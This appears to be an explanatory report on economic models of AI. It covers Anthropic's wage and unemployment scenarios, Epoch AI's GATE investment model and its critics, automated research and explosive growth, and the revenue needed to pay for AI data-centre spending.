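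A productivity gain goes to either wages or the return on capital, so the more the return rises, the less is left for wages. In the substantial scenario, the return rises from 11.5 per cent to about 12 per cent, a relative increase of 4.6 per cent, and the average wage rises by only about 2 per cent. If the return stayed at 11.5 per cent, the average wage would rise by about 5.5 per cent. Wages could fall if AI took over many tasks with only a small saving on each while new capital remained scarce. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

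In the extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Capital income is 81 per cent higher. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. Korinek and colleagues compare the size of this transfer to that of Social Security and Medicare combined, the US public pension and health programmes for older people. They note that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

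### Moving to other jobs

Some cognitive workers have to find jobs elsewhere because automation removes part of their work and those who work with AI need less time for each task. Cognitive work becomes cheaper, so demand for it grows, but with an elasticity of 0.5 the extra demand takes up only about half of the time saved. Demand for electricians, nurses' aides and other workers outside the cognitive group rises because the economy is larger and their work is no easier to do.

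The model simulates the adjustment month by month. Employers in cognitive occupations first stop replacing people who leave, then lay off staff if that isn't enough. A large enough cut in cognitive wages would keep everyone employed, but wages close only half of the remaining gap to that level each year. Each month, employers in growing occupations advertise from a tenth of the jobs they need to fill in the modest scenario to half in the extreme one.

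Displaced workers then search for jobs in both groups, but they are less likely to be hired outside their own. In the modest scenario, an hour of searching in the other group is 17 per cent as effective as an hour in their own, which matches how often people switch in normal times. The substantial scenario lowers this to 8 per cent and the extreme one to 4 per cent, on the grounds that switching will be harder when many people try it at once.

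Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations lose workers faster than other occupations hire them. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 per cent from its mid-2026 level, and unemployment rises by less than one percentage point. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 per cent, and unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent, compared with a peak of just under 10 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis. This unemployment lowers GDP because people between jobs produce nothing.

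### Why faster research adds little by 2030

In this model, faster research has almost no effect by 2030, although many predictions of very fast growth rely on AI speeding up research. The model includes a stock of ideas, the accumulated knowledge that makes workers more productive at every task. In the extreme scenario, this stock is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, and in the substantial scenario it is 0.2 per cent larger.

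One reason is that research spending is a share of GDP, about 3.5 per cent in 2024 and slowly rising. AI increases research spending only by making the economy larger. Research also uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so laboratory work and other physical tasks limit how much AI can speed it up.

Extra research spending also has a small effect at first because it raises a growth rate that is already low. If GDP and research spending are both 5 per cent higher, productivity growth from new ideas rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 per cent a year. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 per cent in the final year instead of 1.67 per cent. Most of the extra GDP comes after 2027, which leaves little time for the extra ideas to accumulate.

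New ideas also become harder to find as the easier discoveries run out. Even if research spending relative to the no-AI path stayed at the extreme scenario's 2030 level, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10 per cent higher than without AI, and that would take decades.

Korinek and colleagues deliberately leave out the feedback that could change this result. In their model, research makes workers more productive but doesn't improve AI or automate any tasks. They set AI's gains and the automation share by hand, so those numbers must already include any benefit from AI improving itself. According to Anthropic's page, the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI. The model shows how such an AI would affect the economy, but not whether one would emerge.

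The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and improvements to machines that already did tasks before 2024. The authors call their research effect a likely lower bound and stop at 2030 largely because they don't model robots. One of them, Peter McCrory, has accepted that standard economic models allow for runaway growth if AI automates innovation itself. But according to Fortune (2026), he doesn't expect it to come as soon or be as large as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast.

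*GATE* includes more of this feedback. Epoch AI reports that growth in the model can exceed 20 per cent once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI automates 27 per cent of the work people did in 2024, and growth is 15.4 per cent. The two automation figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the comparison suggests that the extreme scenario is less explosive than its name implies.

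The model also omits factors that would slow growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that it calculates GDP from supply alone. In practice, people who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work. In the extreme scenario nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet everything the economy can produce still finds a buyer. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises. Axios adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or a pause in AI development.

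### What the reviewers criticised

Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo, David Autor and Ben Moll, commented on an early draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. According to its page, several reviewers said that AI could raise the return on capital, and several that wages in exposed occupations could diverge from wages elsewhere. The published model includes both effects in response.

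The page also lists unresolved criticisms, without attribution. The authors reply to them all together, agreeing that many are limitations of the current model and saying they plan to address many in later versions.

Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model's core assumptions rule out growth in cognitive employment beyond the growth of the workforce. With an elasticity below one, demand for cognitive work never rises enough as it gets cheaper to make up for the time saved, and automation never creates more tasks than it removes. A user who expects cheaper software to lead to more jobs for programmers has to change the elasticity in the equations.

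Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it captures the harm of losing a job only roughly. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, and a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Studies cited in the paper find that displaced workers who find new jobs earn 10 to 20 per cent less than before. The model therefore probably understates the harm, even in scenarios where unemployment barely rises.

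Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. In an essay, Moll and the economist Alex Imas also dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, as Nolan reports. These objections are mostly about likelihood, and the authors attach no probabilities to their scenarios. But when a company presents three scenarios side by side, they can still look equally plausible. Growth in the extreme scenario is also close to the 10 to 15 per cent that Amodei has suggested, according to OODA Loop.

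More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The paper largely concedes this by calling its research effect a lower bound.

Several reviewers wanted the paper to state more clearly that the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centres. Because construction counts towards GDP, growth could outpace the modest scenario for a year or two even if AI had done little for productivity. The model has no such construction boom because capital depends only on the current return, and no company has to decide years ahead whether a data centre will earn back its cost.

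## What happens when investment is decided inside the model?

*GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, derives AI's abilities from a decision about how much of the world's output to invest in AI each year, whereas Anthropic's modellers set those abilities by hand. In *GATE*, investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for further investment.

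This makes it an integrated assessment model, which links a technical system to an economic one so that each affects the other. The term comes from climate research, where such models connect economic growth to emissions and warming.

The technical half builds on a model of AI takeoff that Tom Davidson published with Open Philanthropy in 2023. Takeoff is the period between the first AI systems that matter to the economy and systems that can do all of its work. Davidson assumed that systems trained with more compute (more calculations) can do more tasks, and he introduced a measure of how much extra compute it takes to get from the start of takeoff to its end. Epoch used both ideas and added an economy in which investment is decided within the model. According to the *GATE* paper, no earlier model had this combination.

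### From money to computing power

AI progress in the model depends on effective compute, the number of calculations available each year after allowing for better software:

*C* = *Q* × *S*.

*Q* is the number of calculations that the world's AI hardware can do in a year. *S* is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025 and doubles if new algorithms need half as many calculations for the same result.

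The hardware stock grows when people buy chips and shrinks as old chips fail:

change in *Q* per year = *I* × *H* − 0.3*Q*,

where *I* is the hardware bought, valued at normal prices, and *H* is the number of calculations per year that a dollar of hardware can do, about 10^18 in 2025. A better chip design raises *H*, which helps only with new purchases. Better software raises *S*, which improves every chip already installed.

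Research spending improves both, with diminishing returns. For software,

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−0.32) × *R*^0.14,

where *R* is research spending and *θ* is a constant that sets growth at 70 per cent a year at the start. Doubling research spending speeds up software progress by only 10 per cent. Each tenfold improvement in software roughly halves the rate of progress, because the easier ideas have gone. Progress also slows as hardware and software approach assumed limits.

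Buying hardware quickly costs extra, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. If the year's purchases equal a fraction *g* of the existing stock, the default settings imply that

total cost = normal price × ((1 + 2*g*)^4 − 1) ÷ 8*g*.

Replacing the 30 per cent of hardware that fails each year therefore costs 2.3 times the normal price, and buying as much again as the whole stock costs ten times the normal price. At very high rates of spending, spending 16 times as much buys only about twice as much hardware. The fourth power is an assumption based on judgement. Epoch uses a square for ordinary capital, but chose a steeper curve for compute because chips depend on specialised equipment and materials that are hard to supply quickly.

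### From computing power to automated tasks

Some of the compute trains AI systems, and the rest runs them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the start, and after a threshold the share *f* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(*C*ₜ ÷ *C*₀) ÷ log(*C*₁ ÷ *C*₀).

Here *C*ₜ is the effective compute used to train the largest system, *C*₀ is the threshold and *C*₁ is the amount needed to automate all tasks. The default for *C*₁ is 10^36.5 calculations, and the other defaults imply a *C*₀ of about 10^30.6. Each tenfold increase in compute between these points automates another 15 per cent of tasks.

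A system can also do harder tasks by working on them longer, which the default settings treat as equivalent to a training run up to about 300 times larger. Even so, effective training compute has to grow more than 200-fold from its early 2025 level before AI can do any new tasks, and about 200 million-fold before it can do them all.

The remaining compute runs "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person would. At 2025 prices, the default settings imply that a digital worker needs a tenth of a cent's worth of hardware for the easiest task, about $30 worth for a task of middling difficulty and $1 million worth for the hardest. A task that the system can do only by working longer can need up to 100,000 times more hardware. Large effects appear early in the simulations partly because, once training has caught up, digital workers for the easier half of all tasks cost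 almost nothing.

### From automated tasks to output

Output depends on labour and capital in the usual way:

*Y* = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35.

*K* is capital other than AI hardware, and *T* combines all tasks, whether people or digital workers do them. *A* is total factor productivity, which stays constant, so there is no technical progress outside AI. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, a little higher than the 0.5 in Anthropic's model.

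In an ordinary economy, investment adds machines but not people, so each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. Digital workers remove that limit because investment can add more of them too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that standard growth models generally produce explosive growth once reinvestment can also enlarge the workforce.

Until AI can do every task, the tasks that only people can do limit how large the economy can get. The table shows the largest size it could reach if every automated task had unlimited digital workers and ordinary capital had time to catch up. The values follow directly from the production equations and are relative to an economy without digital workers, which is set to 1.

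| Tasks AI can do | Default settings | Workers cannot change tasks | Elasticity of 0.17 instead of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 346 | 35 | 16 |

If the share of tasks automated rose from 30 to 50 per cent in four years, the default limit would rise by 24 per cent a year. If automation then stopped at 50 per cent, growth would eventually stop too, except for growth from a rising population. A lower elasticity reduces every figure in the table, but at any elasticity the limit rises towards infinity as AI approaches 100 per cent of tasks. The assumption that AI will eventually automate all tasks therefore matters more for long-run growth than the strength of the bottlenecks.

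### The planner's choice

The model's imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also splits compute between training and running AI. The aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(*β* − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *η*) d*t*,

where *c* is consumption per person, *n* is population growth, *β* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With the default *η* of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37 per cent as much to someone who already consumes twice as much.

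The planner therefore has a reason not to invest everything. If consumption grows by 20 per cent a year, people will soon be much richer, so giving up consumption today makes sense only for a return of at least 34 per cent a year (a discount rate of 5 per cent plus 1.45 times 20). A computer solves the problem by starting from a trial plan for 160 years, with five free choices in each year, and adjusting all 800 numbers until it finds no further improvement. The search can go wrong, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result persists.

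### The default run

With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output, and the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, according to Epoch AI. A web summary published with *GATE* three months earlier put the initial share at 20 per cent, or nearly $20 trillion.

Most of the investment comes while AI still adds little to output, as the planner moves resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres. As AI takes over more tasks, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Epoch describes the timing of automation only loosely. Even under conservative assumptions, the world gathers enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economist Seth Benzell puts full automation in the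 default run at 2035 or 2040.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be worth even more. Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of their work and more. Achieving it even a year or two sooner could justify spending tens of trillions of dollars. Investment is also high because the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation will take, has no doubt that it is possible, and counts every benefit to society as a gain. Much of the $25 trillion buys no extra chips, because the cost formula makes such rapid expansion very expensive.

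Actual spending is far below the $25 trillion in the default run. Epoch's simulation starts with the world investing about $200 billion a year in AI hardware, a figure based on spending by the largest AI companies in 2024. Even ten times that amount would be only 8 per cent of $25 trillion. Total saving worldwide is about 27 per cent of output, so the default run would put nearly all the world's normal savings into AI. Nobody invested on that scale in 2025, so the conditions for 23 per cent growth in 2027 have not been met. Epoch thought that growth rate extremely unlikely from the start.

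### How much the add-ons change

Epoch built three optional add-ons to see whether more realistic obstacles would slow the model down.

One add-on deals with externalities, the effects of a decision on people who didn't make it. A company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, because competitors learn from it. The add-on makes the planner underestimate the return on research, by a factor of ten in Epoch's test, and stick to the resulting plan even when the research turns out better than expected. Initial investment barely changes, which is not very surprising because the add-on affects research spending but not hardware purchases.

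Another add-on makes investors uncertain about how much AI will be able to do. In Epoch's test, the planner sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will never do more than 30 per cent of tasks and a 50 per cent chance that it will eventually do them all. Together with the research add-on, this cuts initial AI investment from 24 per cent of world output to 15 per cent (about $16 trillion).

The third prevents workers from changing tasks. People whose work AI takes over cannot help with the tasks that remain, so those tasks become a tighter bottleneck. At 40 per cent automation, the maximum size of the economy falls from 3.7 to 2.2 times what it would be without digital workers.

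With all three switched on, the world economy still grows by 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks. Epoch AI compares this to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30 per cent a year around full automation.

The result is less robust than three add-ons make it seem. The uncertainty affects what the planner believes, but in the simulation AI always ends up automating everything. The pessimistic belief is that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, which is already false in an economy where AI can do 40 per cent. So the test shows how doubt slows investment on the way to full automation, but not what happens if automation stops partway.

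### The gap between modelled and actual investment

The economist Ben Golub points out in a review of the model published by Epoch AI that private investors would choose the same investment as the planner in an economy with complete markets and no externalities. The gap must therefore come from a difference between real investors and the planner, such as the share of the benefits that investors receive, their beliefs about AI, or obstacles that the model leaves out.

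Epoch AI leans towards the view that the world invests too little, though it calls the gap puzzling and says the main cause is hard to identify. Companies capture only part of the value they create, and the research add-on probably understates this. Training an AI system resembles research, since competitors can learn from the result and customers share the gains, but the add-on doesn't reduce the return on training. But Golub points out that AI research can also harm others, for example through dangerous weapons or political instability. Companies ignore those harms too, so he doesn't think it obvious that they do too little research. Competition for a profitable market can also push companies to spend too much.

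Investors may doubt that AI will automate everything, or expect governments to regulate it or tax its profits heavily. In Epoch's uncertainty test, modelled investment is still far above actual investment, but the test assumes a 50 per cent chance of full automation, and many investors may consider that much less likely or much further away. Epoch also mentions the unknown cost of robots and people's tendency to assume that things will stay normal and to copy others.

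The model also leaves out several obstacles that investors face. Firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do the task and enough compute is available, so there is no adoption share like the one in Anthropic's model. Automating manual work requires no special robots. Investors don't have to borrow money, find customers, or worry that a rival's better system will make a new data centre worthless. Adding these obstacles would lower the optimal level of investment, even for an investor who fully believed in the technology.

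The gap alone can't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence that the world underinvests. Epoch's case depends on the model being realistic enough for its optimum to be a useful guide to real investment. The model's planner would spend nearly all the world's savings on AI in the first year, which is a reason to doubt that. It would be more useful to enter companies' actual investment and see how fast the economy grows. Benzell, who teaches at Chapman University, suggested something similar to one of the authors a year before the podcast. He wanted users to set the saving rate themselves, because governments and politics affect it and because the owners of capital may save a different share of their income than workers do.

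### Adding obstacles until the answer looks right

Epoch AI kept the add-ons out of the default run because it worried about forcing a result. It argues that the more bottlenecks a modeller adds to restrain a model, the more readers should ask whether the modeller is steering it towards a desired answer. The economist Robert Pindyck has made a similar complaint about integrated assessment models of the climate.

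The worry is reasonable, but leaving obstacles out is also a choice, and it pushes the result in the other direction. An obstacle should be included if there is evidence for it apart from the result it produces. Companies have taken years to adopt earlier technologies, so an adoption delay would belong in the model even if the default run had looked plausible. There is much less evidence for a tenfold research discount or a 50–50 belief about automation, and a modeller could easily tune either to get a more comfortable growth rate.

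### Golub's review and other objections

Golub recommends publication and praises the distinction between hardware and software progress, which to his knowledge no earlier economic model had made. His main concern is the fixed elasticity between tasks. AI might first make experienced workers more valuable by handling their routine work, then later replace or supervise them. An elasticity that changed over time or differed across the economy could alter the model's main results. The *GATE* paper acknowledges this limitation.

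Golub also objects to the idea that the economy accumulates labour. He argues that software and hardware accumulate, while users switch digital workers on and off as needed. The paper calls labour accumulation a metaphor, and the equations would be the same under either description. Golub asks why the model assumes that a larger AI system is cheaper to run on hard tasks, when companies usually charge more for their largest systems. The larger system may need fewer steps, but he wants the paper to show this with numbers.

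Benzell and his co-host, Andrey Fradkin of Boston University, are harsher. Before and after reading the paper, both put the chance of 20 per cent world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They have several specific complaints:

- Every pair of tasks has the same elasticity. Benzell doubts that anyone could estimate how well trimming a hedge replaces pouring a latte. He thinks most pairs of tasks are easy to substitute but a few are not, and that those few will hold back growth, so he recommends a low elasticity. Epoch replies that even much stricter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a large acceleration.
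- The curve from compute to automation is arbitrary. When Fradkin changed the range of compute over which automation happens, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could shift the results.
- The starting point of 10 per cent automation seems to come from nowhere. Here the paper has an answer. Epoch chose the value that makes the model's spending on compute match its actual share of world output, and found a similar figure in research on automation between 1987 and 2017. Both methods are indirect, but the number isn't a guess.
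- Several companies train similar systems at the same time. Benzell would divide training compute by five to allow for the duplication. On the default curve, this would lower the automated share by about 11 percentage points at any given time, which delays automation without preventing it.
- The model has no new tasks for people, so labour's share of income has to fall. The authors concede this and hope to add new tasks later.

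Their most serious complaint is that the website has no setting for a future without takeoff. With the most pessimistic value it allowed for the compute that full automation requires, Benzell still got world growth of 10 per cent within a decade. Epoch designed the model to study the transition to AI that can do everything, so the simulations always include that transition. This is a legitimate purpose for a scenario model, but it limits what the results can prove. Epoch says its simulations make confident scepticism about explosive growth hard to justify. Many sceptics, however, doubt that AI will automate every task, an assumption the simulations don't test.

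Some AI researchers make the opposite criticism, that the model is too cautious. In the model, productivity outside AI never improves, and AI cannot improve itself much without a huge expansion of the whole economy. Epoch left out wider technical progress partly because such progress can make growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. Fradkin thinks the model is useful mainly because it gives economists and technologists a common set of assumptions to argue about.

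### When AI also does the research

Investment in the model pays for AI research, but AI does none of that research. In models like this, growth tends to level off at a high rate once AI has automated every task, because adding workers and machines doesn't produce new ideas outside AI. In a review of the theory, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not be enough by itself.

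In the equation for software progress, Epoch estimates that the exponent on research is 0.4 when the input is researchers, but lowers it to 0.14 because the model's input is money. If AI did all the software research, and doubling software efficiency doubled the number of digital researchers, an exponent of 0.4 would mean that each doubling multiplied the rate of progress by 2^0.4 because of the extra researchers and by 2^(−0.32) because ideas become harder to find. Progress would speed up by 6 per cent with every doubling, until software neared its limits. With an exponent of 0.14, it would slow down by 12 per cent. The 0.4 comes mainly from data on one chess program, Stockfish, so there is very little evidence for whether progress would speed up or slow down. The calculation also ignores the hardware that researchers need for experiments.

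Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to many kinds of research at once. They model an "innovation network", in which progress and automation in one field make research in others more productive. Better software, for example, helps people design chips, and better chips help software research. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback through the economy. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, so no single field has to meet this condition alone.

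They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated and other fields are only 5 per cent automated, growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning the equations give an infinite growth rate at a finite date. No real economy could do that, so the result is better read as a sign that the model's feedbacks have become stronger than its limits on growth. Bottlenecks between tasks don't prevent the singularity if automation advances quickly enough.

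An earlier, non-mathematical analysis, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, gives rough odds that each feedback could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are personal judgements, and no one has yet directly measured the condition for explosive growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published five months after Davidson and colleagues' paper, lists estimating that condition, with economic feedback included, as future work.

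## How much revenue would pay for the data centres?

Companies that build data centres need paying customers, unlike the planner in *GATE*. Their required revenue is the yearly sales at which the investment earns a stated return over its useful life. A short spreadsheet can calculate it, starting from the companies' planned spending.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure plans that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced by late October 2026. Together, the four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. The example below uses $725 billion.

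### The spreadsheet, cell by cell

| Cell | Value | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outlay | $725 billion | Company plans |
| Useful life | 5 years | Judged |
| Required return | 10% a year | Judged |
| Yearly payment | $191 billion | Calculated |
| Operating margin | 60% | Judged |
| Required revenue | $319 billion a year | Calculated |

The yearly payment works like a mortgage payment, which covers both the loan and the interest on it:

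yearly payment = outlay × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)),

where *r* is the required return and *n* is the useful life in years. At 10 per cent over five years, each dollar of outlay needs 26.4 cents a year, so $725 billion needs $191 billion. The five payments add up to $956 billion, which returns the original outlay and $231 billion on top.

The operating margin here is the share of sales left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before depreciation (the accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its life). With a margin of 60%, sales have to be $191 billion divided by 0.6, or $319 billion a year. The calculation ignores taxes.

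The required revenue depends heavily on useful life, rising to $486 billion a year if everything wears out in three years and falling to $226 billion if it lasts eight. The required return matters less. Raising it to 15 per cent brings the revenue needed to $360 billion a year, while a company that only wanted its money back would need $242 billion.

All these figures cover one year's spending. If the companies spend $725 billion every year, after five years they will have five sets of equipment to pay for, each requiring $319 billion in annual revenue. They will then need about $1.6 trillion a year, and that total will stay the same as new equipment replaces old.

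### Choosing the inputs

Not all of the outlay is for AI, so working out the AI share takes some judgement. Amazon's cloud division made up $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter, and the rest of the company includes warehouses and delivery. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, cites estimates from analysts at Bernstein, UBS and Citi that $400 billion to $500 billion of the big cloud companies' $690 billion outlay was for AI. He assigns the $690 billion to 2025 in some places and 2026 in others, but the AI share is still useful. The midpoint of the estimates is 65 per cent of the total, which would cut the required revenue from $319 billion to $208 billion.

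Some AI spending is also missing from the outlay. Meta owns only 20 per cent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which will cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying for the rest, but Meta's customers will ultimately have to cover the rent.

Buildings last longer than chips, so assuming a single useful life for both is also too simple. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, with lives of 7 to 40 years. If the whole $725 billion is split this way, and equipment lasts five years and buildings 20, the required revenue falls to $257 billion a year. To keep earning revenue from a building, the owner has to replace the chips when they wear out.

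David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argued in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) that a chip's useful life depends more on when newer chips make it too expensive to run than on when it breaks. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had just announced a chip with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor at a 25 per cent higher price. That halves the cost of a calculation, so anyone renting out the older chip would eventually have to charge less.

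Later evidence on how long AI chips last is mixed. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs Global Institute study, puts the usual estimate at four to six years. It reports that Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips still rent for enough to suggest lives of five or six years or more. Older chips can be used for less demanding work once newer ones take over the training of large models. But Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that rents may be high only because computing power is scarce. Dubach thinks three to four years is closer to market practice for AI chips. Assuming a life of three years for equipment and 20 for buildings, the required revenue is $366 billion.

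The 60 per cent margin is harder to check, because companies don't publish the figure for AI data centres. Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion of operating income on $30.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). That is a margin of 36 per cent after depreciation, so 60 per cent before depreciation is plausible if depreciation is about a quarter of revenue. For AI services, Dubach uses a margin of roughly 25 per cent, which would raise the required revenue to $765 billion.

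The required return depends on who provides the money. A company with spare cash can accept a low return for a few years, but lenders expect their interest on time. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. S&P Global (2026) considers the main risk of the present boom to be the move from cash to debt before the returns are proven.

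### Four published versions

In 2024, Cahn estimated the yearly AI revenue needed to pay for the data centres, starting from Nvidia's expected yearly revenue. He doubled it because chips were about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the business buying the computing power could earn a 50 per cent gross margin. The result was $600 billion, which implies Nvidia revenue of about $150 billion. Even with generous guesses about AI sales at ten large technology companies, he found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

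By July 2026, the estimated revenue needed to pay for the data centres had risen to $1.5 trillion. Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, calculates this figure from Nvidia's sales and, separately, by doubling the roughly $750 billion that most forecasters expected the big cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026. He expects the Nvidia-based estimate to become too low because it omits Google's own chips and the rising price of memory.

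The $1.5 trillion is the total that customers must pay over the life of one year's equipment. Spread over five years, it is $300 billion a year, close to the spreadsheet's $319 billion. If the companies spend the same amount on equipment every year, customers must eventually pay $1.5 trillion a year, for the same reason that the $319 billion becomes $1.6 trillion. Comparing Cahn's figure with one year's AI revenue is therefore fair only if spending continues at the same rate.

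Cahn's formula does not include a separate term for the return on capital, so the 50 per cent margin has to cover that and everything else. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, which benefit when computing becomes cheap, and Cahn argues that overbuilding would hurt investors in data centres but help founders.

J.P. Morgan's figure is much lower. The bank wrote in November 2025 that a 10 per cent return on its modelled AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion a year in revenue "into perpetuity", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. That equals $35 a month from every iPhone user. The investment totals more than $5 trillion over five years, according to *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*.

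Ten per cent of $5 trillion is $500 billion, which leaves only $150 billion of the required $650 billion a year for running costs and new chips. If 65 per cent of the $5 trillion goes on equipment that lasts five years, replacing that equipment would cost the full $650 billion a year. Unless the bank applied its 10 per cent to a smaller sum, its revenue figure is too low to keep the data centres running indefinitely. The spreadsheet, which uses separate lifespans for equipment and buildings, gives a required revenue of about $1.8 trillion for the same outlay.

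Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?* that in June 2026 J.P. Morgan raised its estimate of the investment to $5.5 trillion and expected $4.1 trillion of debt to help pay for it. Banks earn fees and interest on such debt, so J.P. Morgan gains if investors believe that revenue will cover the investment.

Bain, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, instead uses the ratio of capital expenditure to revenue. Its *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) estimates that meeting demand for computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year. Bain considers a cloud company sustainable if it spends about a quarter of its revenue on capital expenditure, so the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue. In the spreadsheet, spending $500 billion every year on assets that last five years, with a 10 per cent return, gives a required revenue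 of $2 trillion only if the margin is 33 per cent.

The firms now building data centres spend well above Bain's ratio. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 40 per cent of its revenue, even though that revenue includes all its advertising.

Bain also reports a gap of $800 billion, which is what would remain if companies moved all their own computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) describes the figure as the amount by which revenue is likely to fall short. But Bain doesn't predict that companies will take either step, and the gap would be larger if they didn't.

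| Version | Outlay | Required revenue | Yearly revenue per dollar of outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | More than $5 trillion over five years | $650 billion a year, for ever | $0.13 |
| Cahn, 2026 | $750 billion, once | $1.5 trillion in total | $0.40 over five years |
| Spreadsheet | $725 billion, once | $319 billion a year for five years | $0.44 |
| Bain | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion a year | $0.80 with five-year assets |

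The last column adjusts for the size of the outlay, but its highest figure is still about six times its lowest. J.P. Morgan's figure is low mainly because the bank assumes the revenue will continue forever. Bain's is high because Bain takes its ratio from ordinary cloud businesses, which have many other costs.

Lee and Greenbaum's Goldman Sachs model answers a different question, how much capital the build-out needs. It starts from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and adds the cost of housing and powering the chips. The cost of one chip shows how this works:

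- The chip and its share of the server cost $80,500, and it draws 3 kilowatts.
- Space in a data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, or $45,000 for the chip.
- Cooling and other overheads raise the power needed to 3.6 kilowatts. New power supply at $2,500 per kilowatt adds $9,000.

The chip accounts for 60 per cent of the $134,500 total. Lee and Greenbaum also assume that Nvidia receives 75 per cent of all spending on computing equipment and that 15 per cent of the space needed in 2026 already exists. Together, these inputs imply about $2.10 of capital for every dollar of Nvidia sales, which supports Cahn's first doubling.

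In the model, worldwide investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and totals $7.6 trillion over the six years. Setting the building cost at $11 million or $19 million per megawatt changes the cost per chip by only 9 per cent. Lee and Greenbaum find that the useful life of chips matters most, because chips with a shorter life have to be replaced sooner.

Goldman Sachs calls its model a scenario, not a forecast. Like J.P. Morgan, the bank earns money by raising capital for large companies. The model also can't show whether the investment will pay off, since it takes the demand for Nvidia's chips as given.

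### How much AI revenue is there?

Published figures for AI revenue in 2025 differ by a factor of 40, according to Dubach. The lowest is $37 billion, from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed 495 people who buy AI for American companies. That figure covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The research firm IDC puts businesses' worldwide spending on AI software, hardware and services at $307 billion.

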